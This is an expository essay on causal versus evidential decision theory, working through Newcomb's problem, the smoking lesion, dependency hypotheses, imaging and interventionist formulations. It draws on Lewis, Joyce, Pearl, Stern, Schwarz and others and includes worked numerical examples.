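EU(a) = Σ_s P(a □→ s) × U(a, s).

In Newcomb's problem, let m be the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that the million is in the box. The choice has no influence on the contents, so "if I one-boxed, the million would be there" is true exactly when the million is there. The same goes for "if I two-boxed, the million would be there". Both conditionals have probability m, and therefore

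EU(one-box) = 1,000,000 × m,

EU(two-box) = 1,001,000 × m + 1,000 × (1 − m) = 1,000,000 × m + 1,000.

| Credence that the million is there | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever m is, so the agent doesn't need to know m to choose.

The conditionals an agent uses to evaluate a choice can be read in two ways. Suppose someone facing a perfect predictor takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. On one reading, "If you had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got a million." This reading "backtracks" from the choice to its causes. On the other, "If you had one-boxed, the box would still have been empty, and you would have got nothing." This reading holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences, and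 it is the one CDT needs, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024).

*Two-boxing is irrational* disputes that English conditionals always work in the second way but accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that counterfactuals sometimes don't track the relevant causal relations, and argues that under one plausible interpretation Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with EDT. Stipulating the second reading answers this objection, but it requires an agent to know what its choice influences before it can tell which conditionals to believe.

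### Why these are not conditional probabilities

If P(a □→ s) always equalled P(s | a), Gibbard and Harper's formula would be equivalent to Jeffrey's. In the 1960s, Stalnaker and Ernest Adams considered such an equation for conditionals in general. Lewis proved in 1976 that no conditional can satisfy it except in trivial cases, and restated and extended the proof in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*.

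A fair die shows how the proof works. The probability of a six given an even roll is 1/3. Suppose the proposition "if the roll is even, it is a six" also has probability 1/3, and that the two probabilities stay equal whatever the agent learns about the roll.

1. If the agent learns that the roll is a six, the probability of a six given an even roll becomes 1, so the conditional must also have probability 1.
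2. If the agent learns that the roll is not a six, both numbers must be 0.
3. The agent's present credence in the conditional is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each discovery is. That is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6, which contradicts the assumption that it is 1/3.

In general, the probability of "if A, then C" would have to equal the plain probability of C, so no event could be evidence for any other.

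Alan Hájek later found an argument that does not involve learning. Every proposition about the roll of a fair die has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6. But the probability of a five given that the roll is not a six is 1/5, so no proposition about the roll has that probability. Some defenders of the equation reply that conditionals are not ordinary propositions, but Gibbard and Harper's formula works only if conditionals can be true or false.

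Lewis's result shows only that the probability of a conditional cannot always equal the corresponding conditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, the two differ for a causal reason. The probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.99, while the probability of the conditional "if I one-boxed, I would get the million" is m.

The gap closes once the agent learns what it has done. For an agent that has just one-boxed, "if I one-boxed, the million would be there" is true exactly when the million is there, and the agent now gives that a probability of 0.99. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, regards this collapse as a problem for the debate between the two theories. But the collapse doesn't change the ranking in Newcomb's problem, because the same agent should also have credence 0.99 that two-boxing would have yielded $1,001,000, which makes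 two-boxing still $1,000 better.

### Averaging over dependency hypotheses

Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed versions of CDT that do not require a fact about which outcome each act would have. Lewis's version uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. The formula is

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × U(a, K).

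The agent lists the dependency hypotheses, assigns each a probability, works out how good the act would be under each, and takes the probability-weighted average. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, with probabilities m and 1 − m. Under the first, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Under the second, one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. The result is the same as before. The weights must be the plain probabilities P(K), because using P(K | a) gives EDT's figures of $990,000 and $11,000.

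The clinic has three dependency hypotheses for a patient of unknown age. The patient recovers with either treatment (probability 0.3), only with treatment 0 (0.1), or with neither (0.6). The expected utility is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1. These are the same values as those calculated under intervention.

In Skyrms's version, K is instead a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and C is a specification of factors the agent may influence:

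EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K, a) × U(C, K, a).

In the clinic, K would be the patient's age and C whether the patient recovers. The agent calculates the recovery rate at each age, then averages over ages. This calculation has the same form as the adjustment formula, with K as the variable to adjust for.

It has the same weakness when some combination of act and circumstances has probability zero. With a perfect predictor, an agent might give probability zero to one-boxing when the box is empty, and the utility of that combination would be undefined. Lewis replied that a rational agent is never quite so certain. Any positive credence in the combination, however small, is enough for the calculation.

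An agent can't use just any list of states in place of dependency hypotheses. Suppose it divides Newcomb's problem into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, although the calculation contains no conditional probabilities. This calculation wrongly treats the accuracy of the prediction as independent of the act. Once the predictor has forecast one-boxing, the agent makes the forecast right by one-boxing and wrong by two-boxing.

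Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the correct result even with these states. The probability that the prediction would be right is m if the agent one-boxed and 1 − m if it two-boxed. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 × (1 − m) + 1,001,000 × m, which is again $1,000 more than one-boxing.

### Supposing that the act takes place

James Joyce's version replaces conditioning with a different way of supposing that an act takes place, called imaging. Howard Sobel had earlier proposed a similar theory. A possible world here is a complete way things might be. To image on an act, the agent takes each world in which it does something else and moves that world's probability to the nearest worlds in which it performs the act. Causal relations determine which worlds count as nearest. If P^a is the resulting probability function, then

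EU(a) = Σ_w P^a(w) × U(w).

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it is equally likely to one-box or two-box. Conditioning and imaging on one-boxing change its probabilities as follows:

| World | Original probability | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One-boxes, box empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
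| Two-boxes, box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the two-boxing worlds and scales up the probabilities of the others. Imaging on one-boxing moves each two-boxing world's probability to the one-boxing world with the same contents in the box, because the choice does not influence the contents. The probability of the million therefore stays at 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000. Imaging on two-boxing in the same way gives $501,000.

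For this calculation, the agent needs a probability for every world and a view about where each world's probability should go. Joyce prefers to understand P^a in terms of what would happen if the agent performed the act.

### Deleting the arrow into the act

Pearl's formula is the interventional rule written as a sum:

E[U | do(a)] = Σ_s P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s).

A simple causal graph for Newcomb's problem has arrows from the agent's disposition to both the prediction and the choice, and from the prediction and the choice to the payoff. Intervening on the choice deletes the arrow from disposition to choice. The choice and the prediction are then connected only through their joint effect on the payoff, so P(million | do(one-box)) and P(million | do(two-box)) both equal m, and two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more.

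The agent needs a causal graph and enough probabilities to calculate the act's effect, but it does not have to compare possible worlds. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, warns that the notation P(s | do(a)) is misleading because do(a) is not an event in the original probability space. An agent therefore cannot condition on it. The formula describes a new distribution produced by changing the model. The calculation also assumes that choosing amounts to an intervention.

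### Where the formulas part

The versions of CDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Gallow sets out conditions under which the philosophical formulas must agree. Suppose there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and outcomes include everything the agent cares about. A dependency hypothesis is then a list of Gibbard and Harper's conditionals, one for each act. The probability of a conditional is the total probability of the hypotheses that contain it, so the formula that uses hypotheses and the formula that uses conditionals add up the same quantities in a different order.

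If the world is chancy, a dependency hypothesis can instead specify the chance each outcome would have under each act. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas agree if one list of hypotheses subdivides the other, as long as each hypothesis and act together fix the chances and the agent's credences match them. In the clinic, for example, neither of the two oldest age bands recovers with either treatment, so listing them separately doesn't change the result. Joyce's formula agrees with Lewis's under the same conditions if imaging assigns probabilities according to the chances that would hold under the act.

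The formulas can disagree when there is no fact about what would happen. Gallow's example is a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and returns $1 for heads. Suppose it is not true that the coin would land heads if the agent took the bet, and also not true that it would land tails. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so Gibbard and Harper's sum is also zero, and taking this terrible bet looks as good as declining it. Lewis's formula instead uses the chance of 1/2 for each result and values the bet at −$99.50.

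Sometimes there may be no fact about the chances. Joyce asks how likely it is that a child someone never had would have become a dentist, and he thinks nothing about the actual world settles the answer. Lewis's formula then lacks the hypotheses it needs. Joyce's formula still works, because he requires only that the probability lie between two bounds derived from the agent's expectations about the chances. Without chances, though, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the agent must use its own judgement to set the probability.

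Lewis considered the differences between the versions of causal decision theory (CDT) small. Armendt finds the four earliest (Gibbard and Harper's, Skyrms's, Lewis's and Sobel's) very similar in spirit but calls their differences philosophically significant. Vassend notes that Pearl is less sure than most philosophers that all versions of CDT are equivalent.

### Influence and causation

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory based on counterfactual conditionals differs from CDT and is better. In one of his cases, an agent wants a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If the agent also throws a rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window instead. Throwing takes effort and the window will break either way, but the agent's throw would cause it to break. Hedden objects that a theory judging acts by whether they cause good results should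 count this in favor of throwing.

All existing versions of CDT recommend not throwing, as Hedden acknowledges. Gallow replies that the "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence, meaning whether an outcome depends on what the agent does, rather than to which particular event causes which. The window breaks with probability 1 either way, so throwing would only waste effort.

Lewis's formula includes the value of an act itself, though Hedden also suggests that CDT ignores this value because no act causes itself. In the formula, U(a, K) is the value of everything that happens when the agent performs a under K. Suppose an agent cares only about going for a walk and about having cake instead of jello for dinner. Each is worth 2, and the chance of cake is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The formula gives the walk 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3 and staying at home 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1, a difference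 equal to the value of the walk.

In a third, more difficult case, the agent must choose between two bets on the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that it takes bet A. Bet A pays $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B pays $10 if it is true and loses $1 if it is false. The agent is almost certain that the laws are deterministic, so it expects to win if it takes A and lose if it takes B. Hedden thinks CDT would still recommend B, because B has the better payoff whether the proposition is true or false, and the agent controls neither the initial state nor the laws.

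Gallow answers that the dominance argument fails because a dependency hypothesis must be compatible with every available act, and this proposition is incompatible with taking B. CDT's recommendation then depends on how the conditionals treat the past. On one view, if the agent had chosen differently, the distant past would have been microscopically different, and CDT recommends A. On another, the past would have been the same and a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. On this second view, if p is the agent's credence that it will take A, the expected utilities are 11p − 10 for A and −1 for B, so A is better only if p exceeds 9/11. Hedden's preferred theory gives the same advice as Lewis's on either view of the past.

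Gallow's replies make a strong case that the disagreement is mostly about the name, but they do not settle which view of the past is correct. In cases like the third, an agent needs to know which view is correct before it can apply any version of the theory based on conditionals.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

The best-known objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers can expect to average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that everyone can foresee is worse.

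Defenders of CDT reply that one-boxers do better because they face better opportunities. Among people whose opaque box is full, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. Among people whose opaque box is empty, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. The averages favor one-boxing because most one-boxers have a full box and most two-boxers have an empty one. The clinic's records made treatment 0 look useless for the same reason.

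This reply assumes that the fair comparison is between people facing the same box, which one-boxers dispute. They can point out that the agent does not know which group it is in and that its choice is excellent evidence of which one. The reply will convince readers who already accept the dominance argument, but it gives others little reason to accept that argument. The philosopher Adam Bales concludes that the objection leads to deadlock.

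In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis asks whether a predictor could instead richly reward people for choices that EDT considers irrational. He argues that this fails if the predictor convincingly announces the reward, because the choice then becomes good evidence of the reward and EDT recommends it.

*Riches and Rationality* presents an imagined conversation in which Chloe, who defends two-boxing, reminds Erica, who has one-boxed, of an earlier game where both boxes were transparent. Once an agent can see the contents, its choice gives no further evidence about them, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. EDT's followers will usually find the left box empty, whereas people disposed to leave the visible $1,000 will usually find $1 million there. If wealth showed which choice was rational, EDT would fail in this game as well.

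Some one-boxers think that a perfectly reliable predictor would show one-boxing to be right, because the choice would then be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Sobel replies that a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. Causal decision theorists can accept that it is rational to develop a disposition to one-box before the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may still maintain that one-boxing itself is irrational once the boxes are in place.

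### When the best act is to leave things alone

Vassend offers an argument for CDT that involves no predictors and no common cause of act and outcome. Someone owns a computer that usually works but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and the owner has no technical skill. The owner should leave the computer alone, and can see this without precise probabilities by accepting two claims:

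- Leaving the computer alone does not change the probability that it works well.
- Trying to repair it lowers that probability.

Vassend makes the case more exact with a system in which a hidden condition U influences a component X, and the system works when the two match. He gives no exact probabilities, but if U has two equally likely values and X matches it 90% of the time, the system works with probability 0.9 when left alone. If someone forces X to either value, X no longer responds to U, and the system works with probability 0.5.

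In CDT with causal models, both claims are true. Not interfering leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged, so the probability remains 0.9. Either intervention deletes the arrow from U to X and lowers the probability to 0.5.

Vassend argues that EDT cannot accept both claims. In EDT, the first claim means that the probability of success given non-interference equals the overall probability of success. But the overall probability is a weighted average over everything the agent might do. If the agent is equally likely to leave X alone, force it to one value or force it to the other, the average is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.63. This is lower than the 0.9 given non-interference, so the first claim is false in this case. Conditioning on confounders does not help, because there are none between the act and the outcome.

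The proof requires only that some assignment of probabilities to the acts be consistent with the agent's other credences, so the agent need not have credences about its own acts. This condition is too weak for the argument. An assignment that gives non-interference probability 1 satisfies it, and both claims are then true because the overall probability of success is 0.9. The contradiction arises only if at least one way of interfering has a positive probability. That is a reasonable assumption about an agent that is still deciding, but Vassend's formal condition does not include it.

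Vassend considers three replies for EDT. In the first, a defender of EDT adds the agent's act to the causal graph as a cause of X and chooses conditional probabilities that match the results of intervening. EDT then also recommends leaving the system alone. Vassend answers that this requires two distributions, one for the undisturbed system and one for the system with the agent acting on it, and that only causal reasoning explains why anyone would use both. If defenders of EDT may choose any conditional probabilities, they can match CDT's answer in every case, including the smoking lesion, and the two theories no longer differ.

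The second reply is to give up the first claim and hold that non-interference raises the probability of success. Vassend thinks this has a drawback. If the computer fails about once every three weeks, it seems natural to assign a probability of 2/3 to its working through the next week. But in EDT, the overall probability must also reflect how likely the owner is to attempt a repair. If an attempt would lower the probability to 1/3 and the owner is as likely as not to make one, the overall probability is 1/2. A defender of EDT could answer that the failure record comes from weeks in which nobody attempted a repair. In that case, 2/3 is the probability given non-interference, and a follower of EDT can use it directly to reach the right decision.

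According to the third reply, EDT only specifies which acts are rational, so it does not need to explain how acts affect events. Vassend responds that a complete theory should also capture agents' reasons for choosing, especially when they cannot calculate expected utilities. He adds that EDT needs an account of which conditional probabilities are legitimate. His argument therefore matters most to those who want a decision theory to model the reasoning behind a choice, and it does not show that EDT recommends tampering with the computer.

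The drug and hypertension example also shows that an agent using causal models may have an option besides setting a variable to some value. Vassend thinks interventionist decision theorists have overlooked this option because many of them treat every decision as an intervention. A calculation that compared only do(X=0) with do(X=1) would have left out the better option of letting the physicians follow their inclinations.

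## Checking whether a choice counts as an intervention

The interventional rule evaluates an act by replacing the equation that normally produces it. When an official orders one treatment for everyone in the clinic, the order replaces the physicians' usual way of choosing. It is less clear that an agent replaces anything when it makes its own decision, because its deliberation may be part of the process that the original equation describes. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is over whether such a decision counts as an intervention.

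### One formula and two events

In Glymour and Meek's account, causal and evidential decision theorists can both use Jeffrey's formula and weight outcomes by conditional probabilities. They disagree about whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about.

We can treat the intervention as an event by adding a variable I to the causal graph, with an arrow into the act. When I has the value "no intervention", the act depends on its usual causes. Each of the other values sets the act regardless of those causes. I must not be an effect of any variable in the graph or share a common cause with one, and it may affect the outcome only through the act. In this enlarged model, an agent can condition on an intervention if the agent gives that value of I a positive probability. Vassend pointed out that conditioning on an intervention is impossible in the original model.

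The rest follows from the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption about causal graphs. It requires each variable to be independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. In the smoking lesion, the only path from I to cancer is I → smoking ← lesion → cancer. Smoking is a collider on this path and blocks it, provided the agent has no information yet about whether it will smoke. I is therefore independent of cancer, and

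P(cancer | smoking) = 0.50, but P(cancer | I = smoke) = 0.35.

Conditioning on the acts therefore favors abstaining, but conditioning on the interventions favors smoking. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, but intervening to one-box leaves the probability of that at m, the agent's current credence.

Glymour and Meek think the right advice depends on what the agent believes about the causes at work in its decision, as the philosopher Stern (2016) explains in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. They do not claim that every decision is an intervention. Pearl, by contrast, uses do(a) for every genuine decision. His reason is a distinction he draws in his textbook *Causality* between an act, which an observer sees from outside, and an action, which the agent is still deliberating about. An observer can predict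 an act and treat it as evidence of the agent's motives, but an action is not evidence for the agent still considering it.

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's proposal to agents who have information about the future. He also recommends drawing a causal model of any disputed decision problem, to make explicit the exact question and the assumptions about the problem's structure. In this framework, as Stern stresses, the argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem needs the premise that choosing is intervening, in addition to the causal facts.

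### Choices that leave no room for an intervention

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the required event always exists. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's character fully determines its choice. The predictor sometimes errs, but only because its view of that character is imperfect. The choice then has no further cause for the variable *I* to represent, but the agent still has to weigh its options. Schwarz adds that hardly anyone thinks robots have undetermined free will, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them.

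The objection is strongest against the proposal to condition on an intervention. In a structural causal model, an analyst can always replace the equation that makes the choice follow from character with "choice = one-box". This gives a well-defined probability of m, even if no event in the world could make the same change. But the analyst then needs some other reason to think the altered model describes the agent's situation.

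Stern considers a predictor that is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far. The choice then cannot differ from the prediction, so the agent cannot be intervening. He thinks EDT gives the right advice here, since one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

With an imperfect predictor, the agent's choice may not count as an intervention either. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent has no control over air pressure, so its decision cannot cause an error. The same is true if the errors happen by chance, with no hidden cause. In both cases, Stern would condition on the act, which gives an expected payoff of $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing.

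Pearl and the philosopher J. L. Mackie would reply that an agent whose choice is already determined has no decision to make. Stern answers with Michael Dummett's argument that the thought that a psychologist already knows what someone will choose may fill that person with despair, but will not help them decide. Deliberation would be pointless only if the agent would do the same thing whatever it decided, for example if it could not leave the second box behind. Determinism does not imply this, because the agent's decision can be one of the causes that determine its act.

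Dummett's argument makes a good case that agents whose choices are determined still make real decisions, but it gives less support to the claim that they should one-box. A causal decision theorist can accept that the choice is real and determined and still ask what each act would bring about. The formulas of Gibbard and Harper and of Lewis evaluate acts this way without any premise about interventions.

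### Interventions that the agent does not control

An event can also meet the technical definition of an intervention and still be useless for deliberation. In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent's disposition usually determines its choice, but random electromagnetic fluctuations in its muscles occasionally make it take one box or both. Such a fluctuation is an intervention because it sets the act, is independent of the disposition and the prediction, and affects the payoff only through the act. Conditioning on it gives the answer that causal decision theorists want.

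But the agent cannot decide to produce a fluctuation, and its beliefs and desires do not affect the fluctuations. The resulting probability therefore describes what to expect if the agent's arm twitches. To exclude such cases, a theory could require that the agent's own decision determine the act. The decision would then have to be independent of the prediction, which is doubtful in Newcomb's problem because the predictor is good at forecasting decisions.

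### When the intervention is itself evidence

Suppose that the agent's decision really is an intervention and that the agent knows this. Schwarz develops an argument of Stern's to show that conditioning on the intervention can still go wrong. The agent is unsure about the chances and divides its credence equally between two hypotheses, H1 and H2. Under each, the intervention and a good outcome are independent:

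| | Chance under H1 | Chance under H2 | Agent's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention occurs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Good outcome occurs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both occur | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The credence in the good outcome, conditional on the intervention, is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Learning of the intervention raises the credence in H1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and H1 makes the good outcome likely. The calculation is the same as for the coin of unknown bias.

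In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern gives a more everyday example. One forecaster puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai both at 0.8, and another puts both at 0.4. Someone who finds the two forecasters equally credible should have credence 0.6 in bad air in Shanghai. If it then rains in New Orleans, that credence should rise to 2/3, because the rain is evidence for the first forecaster's chances, even though the weather in one city has no effect on the air in the other. The Markov condition therefore constrains the chances in each causal hypothesis, but not the credences of someone who is unsure which hypothesis is true.

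The difference can change a decision. Suppose that in Schwarz's example the good outcome is worth 100 and intervening reduces utility by 10. The chance of the good outcome is 0.82 conditional on intervening and 0.18 conditional on not intervening, so the expected utilities are 82 − 10 = 72 and 18. An agent that conditions on the intervention will therefore intervene, which gives up 10 units of utility for something that has no effect under either hypothesis.

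Stern's repair, which he published in 2017, is to keep the credences in the hypotheses fixed while comparing acts:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × E[U | do(a), K].

K now ranges over causal hypotheses, each consisting of a causal graph and its chances. Under H1, intervening is worth 90 − 10 = 80 and not intervening is worth 90. Under H2, intervening is worth 0 and not intervening is worth 10. The averages are 40 for intervening and 50 for not intervening, so the agent does not intervene and saves its money.

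The formula has the same form as Lewis's. Stern considers his hypotheses easier to use than Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which must specify everything the agent cares about. A causal graph can leave out most of the world, as long as it includes the common causes of the variables in it.

The formula also covers uncertainty about what causes what. The records of smoking and cancer, for example, fit both the lesion model and one in which smoking itself causes cancer. Let q be the agent's credence in the lesion model. In that model, smoking is worth −25 and abstaining is worth −35. In the other, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining is worth −20. The expected utilities are 15q − 40 for smoking and −15q − 20 for abstaining, so the agent should smoke only if q is above 2/3.

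### Whether fixed credences make interventions redundant

Schwarz points out that Stern's formula is causal in two ways, because it holds the credences in the hypotheses fixed and replaces acts with interventions. He suggests that fixed credences are enough. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use one causal model in which the opaque box certainly contains the million and another in which it is certainly empty. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each model, even if the agent conditions on the ordinary act. The theory then doesn't need interventions, which may not exist or may be outside the agent's control. It is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the hypotheses.

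Schwarz withdrew part of this suggestion in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. If a model assigns probability 1 to the million, the contents of the box no longer vary with the prediction. The graph would then fit the probabilities equally well without the arrow from prediction to contents. The graph with the arrow therefore violates the minimality condition, widely treated as an axiom of causal modelling, which forbids any arrow that could be removed with the Markov condition still satisfied. An analyst could keep the arrow by assigning unusual conditional probabilities, but these would already have the causal relations built into them.

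Schwarz concludes that an orthodox causal model of Newcomb's problem probably has to treat it as a single hypothesis, at least if the agent knows how accurate the predictor is. Fixed credences then make no difference, because there is only one hypothesis to weight. The agent's decision can hardly be an independent intervention, since the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen it. Schwarz therefore thinks even Stern's theory recommends acting on a mere correlation in such cases. This made him more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory at all.

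This difficulty is less serious for structural causal models. The equation that makes the contents depend on the prediction stays in the model even when the agent knows the values of all the background variables. But in a deterministic model those values also fix the choice. The other act then has probability zero, so its conditional expected utility is undefined. An analyst can still evaluate that act by replacing the equation for the choice, so interventions are not redundant in these models.

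In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes his earlier rejection of the conditional formula as somewhat hasty. Conditioning on an intervention I gives

P(outcome | I) = Σ_K P(K) × P(I | K) × P(outcome | K) / Σ_K P(K) × P(I | K),

if the outcome is independent of I under each hypothesis. Suppose P(I | K) is the same number under every hypothesis. That number then cancels, and what remains is the agent's original credence in the outcome. If H1 and H2 had both given the intervention a chance of 0.5, learning of it would have left the credence in the good outcome at 0.5.

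Stern considers two principles that would ensure this. Under Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that it will take each option; under Chance Indifference, only if every option has the same chance. Either principle would let a causal decision theorist use Jeffrey's formula without fixed credences, at least when the agent has no information about the effects of its act.

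Both principles make strong assumptions about agents. Under Chance Indifference, a habitual smoker with a 90% chance of lighting the next cigarette is not making a genuine choice about it. Chance Transparency allows for habits but requires agents to know the exact chances of their own decisions, which few people do. Stern does not claim that either principle is true, and he says that anyone who finds Chance Indifference naive may have the start of an argument against CDT's recommendations. Fixed credences achieve the same result with weaker assumptions about agents, but they require giving up Jeffrey's formula.

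### Agents who are unsure whether they are intervening

An agent may also have no firm view about whether its decision is an intervention. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, first considers a weighted average. If C is the agent's credence that it is intervening, the value of an act is

C × E[U | do(a)] + (1 − C) × E[U | A=a].

With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, one-boxing is better by $899,000 if the agent is not intervening and worse by $1,000 if it is. The weighted average therefore favors one-boxing unless C, the agent's probability that it is intervening, exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%.

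This formula can count the same exceptions twice. In one of Stern's examples, ten of a hundred players have free will that makes their choices unpredictable, and none of them knows it. The predictor is right about the other ninety and about half of these ten, which makes it 95% accurate overall. If both groups choose each option equally often, one-boxing has an average advantage of 0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $899,000. Ordinary conditioning on the act already gives this figure. The weighted formula with C = 0.1 adjusts for the ten unpredictable players again and gives $809,000.

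Stern rejects the weighted average for a different reason, which he illustrates with Moriah, a girl who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. In her community, iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, and an obsession with Halloween causes children to have yellowish skin and become outcasts at school. Moriah is sure that iron deficiency isn't influencing her intention, but she suspects that the obsession may be. In the second term of the formula, yellowish skin counts as evidence both of fatigue and of being an outcast, although she knows that her choice is no evidence of fatigue.

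His solution is to evaluate the intention to perform the act:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × U(intending a, K).

The hypotheses now also specify what influences the intention. In some of Moriah's hypotheses, intending to colour her skin is a sign that she will be an outcast, but it is not a sign of fatigue in any of them. If she were certain that nothing in the graph influenced her intention, the formula would give the same result as the interventional rule.

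In the smoking lesion, suppose the agent is certain that the lesion model is correct and has credence q that its intention is independent of the lesion. Suppose also that if its intention is not independent, it is as strong a sign of the lesion as smoking is in the records. The expected utilities are then 15q − 40 for smoking and −15q − 20 for abstaining, the same as for the agent that was unsure whether smoking causes cancer. The agent should again smoke only if q is above 2/3, a result that most philosophers reject.

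Stern accepts this result and suggests that it seems wrong because people may imagine themselves as legislators deciding whether to ban smoking. A ban would be an intervention on the population, but the lesion may partly cause a smoker's own decision.

A causal decision theorist can reply more directly that Stern's hypotheses describe how the lesion works but leave open whether this agent has it. Lewis's hypotheses would specify both, and smoking would then be better by 10 for any value of q. EDT and CDT therefore still disagree, but about how much a hypothesis must specify. An agent that can record its inclination before it acts may be able to avoid part of the problem, because its inclination may already provide the evidence that its intention would have provided.

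### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, approaches the relation between the two operations from the other side. Someone who learns only that an act took place should condition on the act. Someone who learns that the act "has been made true" has more evidence and should condition on all of it. In Huber's analysis, the extra information is that the background circumstances are still whatever they were before. If u stands for a complete setting of the background variables, then

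P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) × P(u).

If the causal graph is available, the direct causes of the act can replace u, which gives the adjustment formula again. Huber also notes that the resulting distribution is an instance of imaging, the operation used in Joyce's version of CDT. He concludes that CDT, in the version of Glymour, Meek and Hitchcock, is a form of EDT that takes all the agent's evidence into account.

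The formula uses conditional probabilities but weights them by P(u), the probabilities from before the act. This weighting separates CDT's calculation from EDT's, so a follower of EDT would still want a reason for it.

The formula also requires positivity, which does not hold in the clinic. Huber acknowledges this and notes that a causal model's equations can supply the missing values. But the calculation then depends on those equations, not on conditional probabilities.

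Huber says that a decision maker's evidence "often" includes the information that the decision maker alone brings about the act. This is plausible for ordinary choices, but the two sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem disagree about whether it holds there.

### Choosing with evidence about the result

So far the agent has had no information about the effects of its act. If a reliable crystal ball provides that information, an intervention can become evidence about things it does not influence, even when the agent is certain of the causal model. Stern calls such decisions exotic in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*.

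Some of them are straightforward. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle reveals that the agent's lungs will blacken. Hitchcock proposes that the agent first model its act as an intervention and then condition on what it knows about the future:

P(cancer | do(a), lungs blacken).

If the agent conditioned on the oracle's news before intervening, it would learn only that its lungs would blacken if it left things alone. In Hitchcock's order, the agent intervenes first, so the news means that its lungs will blacken whatever it chooses. Smoking then makes no difference to the risk of cancer, so an agent that enjoys smoking may as well smoke.

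The proposal has a problem when the foreseen event has another cause that matters to the agent. Stern describes a case by Nevin Climenhaga in which a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. An agent sees in an infallible crystal ball that its own door will be down tomorrow. The agent could also kick the door down, which would hurt a little and would not deter the burglar.

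Suppose only the agent's kick or a burglar could bring the door down, and that kicking is a loss of 1 and a burglary a loss of 1,000. The fallen door is a collider, because the kick and the burglary both cause it. If the agent kicks, the kick explains the fallen door, and the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000. If it doesn't kick, only a burglar can explain the fallen door, so a burglary is certain. Hitchcock's method therefore recommends kicking, although the kick has no influence on the burglar.

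Stern's remedy is to treat the foreseen event as the result of an intervention too, and to calculate P(y | do(a), do(e)), where e is the event. This deletes the arrows from the kick and the burglary into the door:

| Treatment of the fallen door | Chance of burglary if the agent kicks | Chance if it refrains | Expected utility of kicking | Expected utility of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on it | 0.001 | 1 | −2 | −1,000 |
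| Set it by intervention | 0.001 | 0.001 | −2 | −1 |

Refraining is better by 1 for any credence in the burglary, not just 0.001, as long as the credence is the same for both acts.

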